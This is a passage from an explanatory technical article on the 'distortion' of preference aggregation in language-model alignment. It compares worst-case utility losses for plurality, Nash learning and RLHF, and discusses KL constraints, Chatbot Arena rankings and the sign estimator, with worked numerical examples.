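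Plurality, which picks the response that the most raters rank first, has a limited loss if each rater's utilities add up to 1. With $m$ responses, at least $1/m$ of the raters rank the winner first, and each of them gets a utility of at least $1/m$ from it. The winner's average utility is therefore at least $1/m^2$, and no response can average more than 1. Gölz and colleagues note that the worst-case loss of any rule that picks a winner without randomness grows at least as fast as $m^2$. Rules that pick at random can do better, but their worst-case loss still grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$. These guarantees are of little use for a language model, which can write an enormous number of responses.

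### How distances limit the loss

The loss is much smaller if each rater has an ideal point and their dissatisfaction with a response equals its distance from that point. The best response is then the one with the lowest average distance from the raters' ideal points, and distortion is the chosen response's average distance divided by the best response's.

In the example with four responses, let $s$ be the distance between A and B. Two thirds of raters prefer B to A, so each of them is at least $s/2$ from A, and A's average distance from all raters is at least $s/3$. By the triangle inequality, B is at most $s$ further than A from the third who prefer A, so B's average distance exceeds A's by at most $s/3$. B's average is therefore at most twice A's, and the same argument works for C and D.

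The triangle inequality links how bad the options are for the two groups. B can be much worse than A for the minority only if A and B are far apart, and in that case A must also be bad for the majority who prefer B. Without a metric, the minority could care enormously about the choice while the majority barely cared.

If a share $p$ of raters prefer one response to another, the same steps show that its average distance is at most

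$$1 + \frac{2(1-p)}{p} = \frac{2}{p} - 1$$

times the other's. This is 2.33 for a 60% majority and 3 for an even split. A Condorcet winner therefore never has more than three times the lowest possible average distance, however many responses there are.

No deterministic rule can guarantee that the winner's average distance from raters is less than 3 times that of the best response. Suppose raters split evenly between two responses that are two units apart. Those who chose the loser might be located exactly at it, while the others are almost midway between the two and only slightly prefer the winner. The winner's average distance is then about 1.5 and the loser's about 0.5. Tossing a coin would give an expected average distance of about 1, or twice the best.

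The guarantee is harder to prove when a majority cycle leaves no Condorcet winner. A 2018 paper by Anshelevich and colleagues showed that Copeland's rule stays within a factor of 5. In 2020 Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved that some response always stays within a factor of 3, and in 2022 Kizilkaya and Kempe found a simple rule, Plurality Veto, that always picks such a response. Each response starts with one point for every rater who ranks it first. Raters then take turns removing a point from whichever remaining response they like least, and the last response with any points wins. Charikar and colleagues later showed that a randomized rule can guarantee a factor slightly below 3.

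These bounds require unsquared distances, because squared distances don't obey the triangle inequality. Squaring the distances in the even-split example raises the factor from 3 to 5. The metric also rules out some plausible tastes. Gölz and colleagues point out that if one rater likes two responses, anyone else who likes one of them must also like the other fairly well. For example, if one rater enjoys both a technical explanation and a joke, the model can't represent another who enjoys the explanation but strongly dislikes the joke.

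### Mistakes reveal some of what rankings hide

Gölz and colleagues drop the metric and assume that raters make mistakes. Each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model based on those utilities, with the same choice sharpness $\beta$ for everyone. At $\beta = 5$, a rater chooses a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, but chooses a response that is only 0.1 better in 62%. Win rates therefore contain some information about strength of preference, which error-free rankings don't.

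If the chance of choosing a response rose in a straight line with the gap in utility, the win rate would reveal the average gap exactly. The logistic curve isn't straight, but it lies between straight lines. For positive gaps, it is below the line that touches it at zero, which has a slope of $\tfrac14$, and above the line that joins its values at 0 and $\beta$, which has a slope of

$$\ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12}{\beta}$$

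For negative gaps, the two lines change places. Averaging over raters, with $U(y)$ for the average utility of $y$, gives

$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac14\,U(y) - \ell\,U(y')\right)$$

This is enough to prove the guarantee for Nash learning. Its policy wins at least half the time against any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. If $y$ comes from the Nash policy and $y'$ from the best policy, the left side is at least zero on average, so the right side must be too. Rearranging shows that the best policy's average utility is at most $K$ times the Nash policy's, where

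$$K = \frac{1/4}{\ell} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

$K$ is about 2.5 at $\beta = 5$ and close to $\beta/2$ for large $\beta$. The number of responses doesn't appear in the formula.

No method can guarantee a loss factor below $K$ from one comparison per rater when there are many responses. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a minority cares a lot about one special response and everyone else slightly prefers all the others. At $\beta = 5$, for example, 19.9% of raters get a utility of 1 from the special response and nothing from the rest, while the other 80.1% get nothing from it and 0.1 from each of the others. Every win rate is then exactly 50%. The special response has an average utility of 0.199 and each of the others 0.080, but a developer who sees only the comparisons can't tell which response is special. With many responses,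 a guess will almost certainly miss it, and raters will lose a factor of about 2.5 in average utility.

Two comparisons from the same rater could reveal the special response, because the raters who love it would choose it both times. But most voting rules don't use this information. Gölz and colleagues prove that even with several comparisons per rater, the same lower bound applies to any rule that seldom picks a Condorcet loser, a response that loses to every other response in a majority vote. They show that RLHF and Nash learning seldom pick one when nothing limits how far the policy can move.

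### Why RLHF has a weaker guarantee

Without such a limit, RLHF always picks the Borda winner. The Borda winner has the highest average win rate against the comparison candidates, but it may lose to the response with the highest utility. The proof therefore has to compare both of them with the average candidate and use the straight lines twice, which gives a bound of $K^2$ instead of $K$.

The worst-case distortion of RLHF lies between a lower bound that Gölz and colleagues calculate from an example with three responses and an upper bound of $K^2$. The table gives both bounds for three values of $\beta$. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

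| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

For large $\beta$, RLHF's lower bound approaches $\beta$, about twice the figure for Nash learning. The guarantees get worse as raters become more reliable, because reliable raters choose a slightly better response nearly as often as they choose a much better one. But the results assume unlimited comparisons. With small $\beta$, a developer needs more comparisons to average out the noise, so the guarantees aren't a reason to want careless raters.

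### When the policy must stay close to where it started

RLHF can do far worse when the policy has to stay close to the base policy. Gölz and colleagues model this requirement as a fixed limit on KL divergence and prove that the limit is equivalent to a KL penalty. They compare each method with the best policy within the same limit. If they compared it only with policies that were no further from the base policy than the one it produced, a method that never changed the base policy would seem perfect.

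This invented example follows their construction, with $\beta = 5$. A developer trains a small model on comparisons that come mostly from a much stronger model. The stronger model writes expert answers, which the small model almost never produces.

| Response | Utility for 97% of raters | Utility for 3% of raters | Average utility | Share of comparison candidates | Share of base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
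| Expert | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | 99% | Almost 0% |
| Basic | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 0.5% | 50% |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.5% | 50% |

Raters choose the basic answer over the niche one 71% of the time. But almost every comparison involves the expert answer, and the niche answer beats it more often than the basic answer does (3.6% versus 3.2% of the time). The niche answer therefore has a higher Borda score and a higher reward than the basic one.

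With no limit on the policy, this mistake would do no harm, because the expert answer has the highest reward. But suppose the limit lets the policy choose freely between the basic and niche answers, while the expert answer is too rare in the base policy for the trained policy to reach it. RLHF then moves to the niche answer and gets an average utility of 0.03, when 0.194, 6.5 times as much, was possible. Even the untrained policy did better, with an average of 0.112. Nash learning compares only policies within the limit, so it moves to the basic answer.

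The loss grows exponentially with $\beta$. In a similar example at $\beta = 10$, with a basic answer worth 0.1 and a minority of 0.02%, the loss is a factor of about 500 if expert answers dominate the comparisons even more. Gölz and colleagues also prove that if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited even at a fixed $\beta$. Nash learning's distortion is still at most $K$ in all these cases, whatever the base policy and the limit.

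But the example needs a very weak KL penalty as well as very lopsided data. The fitted rewards of the basic and niche answers differ by only about 0.05. If the base policy never writes expert answers, the trained policy gives the niche answer 62% of the time at a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. The best policy at the same distance from the base has only 1.4 times as much average utility. For the trained policy to give the niche answer 99% of the time, the penalty would have to be about 0.01.

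A more recent analysis is also more favorable to RLHF. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) study a version that clips the fitted rewards to keep them from becoming too extreme. They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the distribution of responses in the comparisons and that of the base policy. If $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the two distributions, the distortion in a representative case grows roughly like $\beta B$. When the distributions match, it grows only in proportion to $\beta$, as for Nash learning. They conclude that a mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

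This suggests that developers should be safer using comparisons of responses their own model wrote, like most of those in InstructGPT's dataset, than comparisons of another model's responses. But if the model changes during training and the developer uses the new version as the base policy, the old comparisons will no longer match it.

### Leaderboards

Chatbot Arena effectively ranks language models by Borda score, so the bounds for RLHF without a closeness limit apply to it too. Here a model's average utility depends on both the users and their prompts. Gölz and colleagues conclude that, when $\beta$ is large, some other model on the leaderboard could be about $\beta$ times as useful as the top-ranked one.

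Suppose that 19% of prompts are hard programming tasks. Users get a utility of 1 from a specialist model, which solves these tasks, and 0 from a generalist, which doesn't. On the other 81%, they get 0.1 from the generalist and 0 from the specialist. At $\beta = 5$, the generalist wins 50.5% of the votes and ranks first, but the specialist's average utility is 0.19, more than twice the generalist's 0.081.

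A leaderboard can also misrank models if it chooses its pairs unevenly. As of May 2025, Chatbot Arena showed new and highly ranked models more often than others, so it didn't draw the two models in a pair independently. For some such patterns, there is no limit on how much more useful a lower-ranked model could be than one ranked above it. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether Chatbot Arena's own pattern causes large errors. They suggest testing whether maximal lotteries or Copeland's rule would rank models more reliably. Halpern and colleagues report that researchers have already used maximal lotteries to evaluate AI systems.

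Separate rankings for programming, writing and other tasks would address the example more directly, because the specialist would come first in programming and the generalist elsewhere. Users could then consult the ranking that fits their work. Separate rankings wouldn't help when users write the same kind of prompt but want different things from the answer.

### How to read the bounds

The size of these losses depends on where utility is zero. If the ordinary answers in the leaderboard example were worth 0.8 and 0.7 instead of 0.1 and 0, no vote would change, since votes depend only on differences in utility. But the specialist's average would be 0.757 and the generalist's 0.648, making the specialist only 17% better instead of more than twice as good. A distortion of 2.5 therefore has a clear meaning only if zero utility has one, such as an answer that is no better than none.

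The bounds also assume that everyone's utilities fit on the same scale from 0 to 1. This limits how much any rater's strong feelings can count, even if a wrong answer would be dangerous for that rater. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example without that limit, in which 70% of users gain 1 unit of utility from a response and 30% lose $M$ units. RLHF prefers the response however large $M$ is, so the average loss can grow without limit. This is consistent with the bounds, because scaling these utilities down to fit between 0 and 1 without changing anyone's choices requires a larger $\beta$, and the bounds grow with $\beta$.

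Even on a common scale, these are worst cases, and many populations lose much less. In the earlier population, 80% of raters prefer $y$ by 1.09 and 20% prefer $y'$ by 5. Dividing by 5 puts the gaps on the scale from 0 to 1, with $\beta = 5$. If each rater's less preferred response is worth zero, $y$ has an average utility of 0.174 and $y'$ has 0.2. RLHF wrongly picks $y$, but $y'$ is only 1.15 times as good. Gölz and colleagues consider even the worst case for Nash learning reasonable. If raters choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

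Raters' losses in real training can also exceed the bounds, because the bounds cover one prompt at a time and assume that the policy can give each prompt its own best mix of responses. The bounds for RLHF therefore don't account for how shared parameters can reverse unanimous preferences.

A policy can achieve the highest possible average utility and still leave some raters with nothing. Suppose 60% of raters get a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from another, and the other 40% get the reverse. Always giving the first response achieves the best possible average, 0.6, but the 40% get zero. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the whole population but not the groups within it, and examines whether one policy can meet the guarantee for several chosen groups at once, even if they overlap. Such a policy could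 use what a chatbot knows about each user, such as their custom instructions and saved memories, to give different mixes of responses to different people.

### Losses with simulated raters

We have much less evidence about how large the losses are in practice. Aouad and colleagues simulated a panel of people, calibrated to real users, and compared fitted rewards with the panel's true average utilities. Standard RLHF ranked pairs of responses differently from the true average 12% of the time. Their own method, the sign estimator, reduced this to 8%.

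The sign estimator changes only the loss function and needs no rater IDs. Its loss depends only on whether the fitted scores put the two responses in the order the rater chose, not on how far apart the scores are. With enough data, it therefore favors scores that agree with the majority on each pair. If tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority's choice is also the response with the higher average utility, because the raters above and below the average balance.

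Aouad and colleagues also explain why the usual loss does worse. In a linear model where the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, RLHF recovers an average of raters' tastes, weighted by the average variance of each rater's choices. Raters who are nearly certain of their choices have little variance, so they get little weight. On a single pair, a rater who is indifferent has a variance of 0.25, while a rater with a gap of 5 between the two responses has a variance of less than 0.007.

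Symmetry is a strong assumption, though. If it held exactly, majorities would always prefer the option with higher average utility and could never form a cycle, so the Cyclic population violates it. The population with the small, intense minority also violates it, and there the sign estimator would pick $y$, as RLHF does. The simulation was run without assuming symmetry, which makes the improvement from 12% to 8% more convincing.

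The researchers also measured the angle between the fitted taste vector and the true average, which fell from 63° to 41°. If the differences between responses were equally likely to point in any direction, the two vectors would disagree on 35% of pairs at the first angle and 23% at the second. The observed rates were much lower, which suggests that the simulated pairs differed mostly in ways that the fitted vector captured correctly. The same reward model could therefore make more errors on a different set of responses.

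Neither measure shows how much utility raters lost. Raters lose little from disagreement on 12% of pairs if the responses in those pairs are almost equally good on average, but they lose a lot if a minority cares intensely about them. No one seems to have published measurements of this loss with real raters of language models. A developer could estimate it by having a sample of raters make each comparison several times, if they assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that utilities are comparable across raters.
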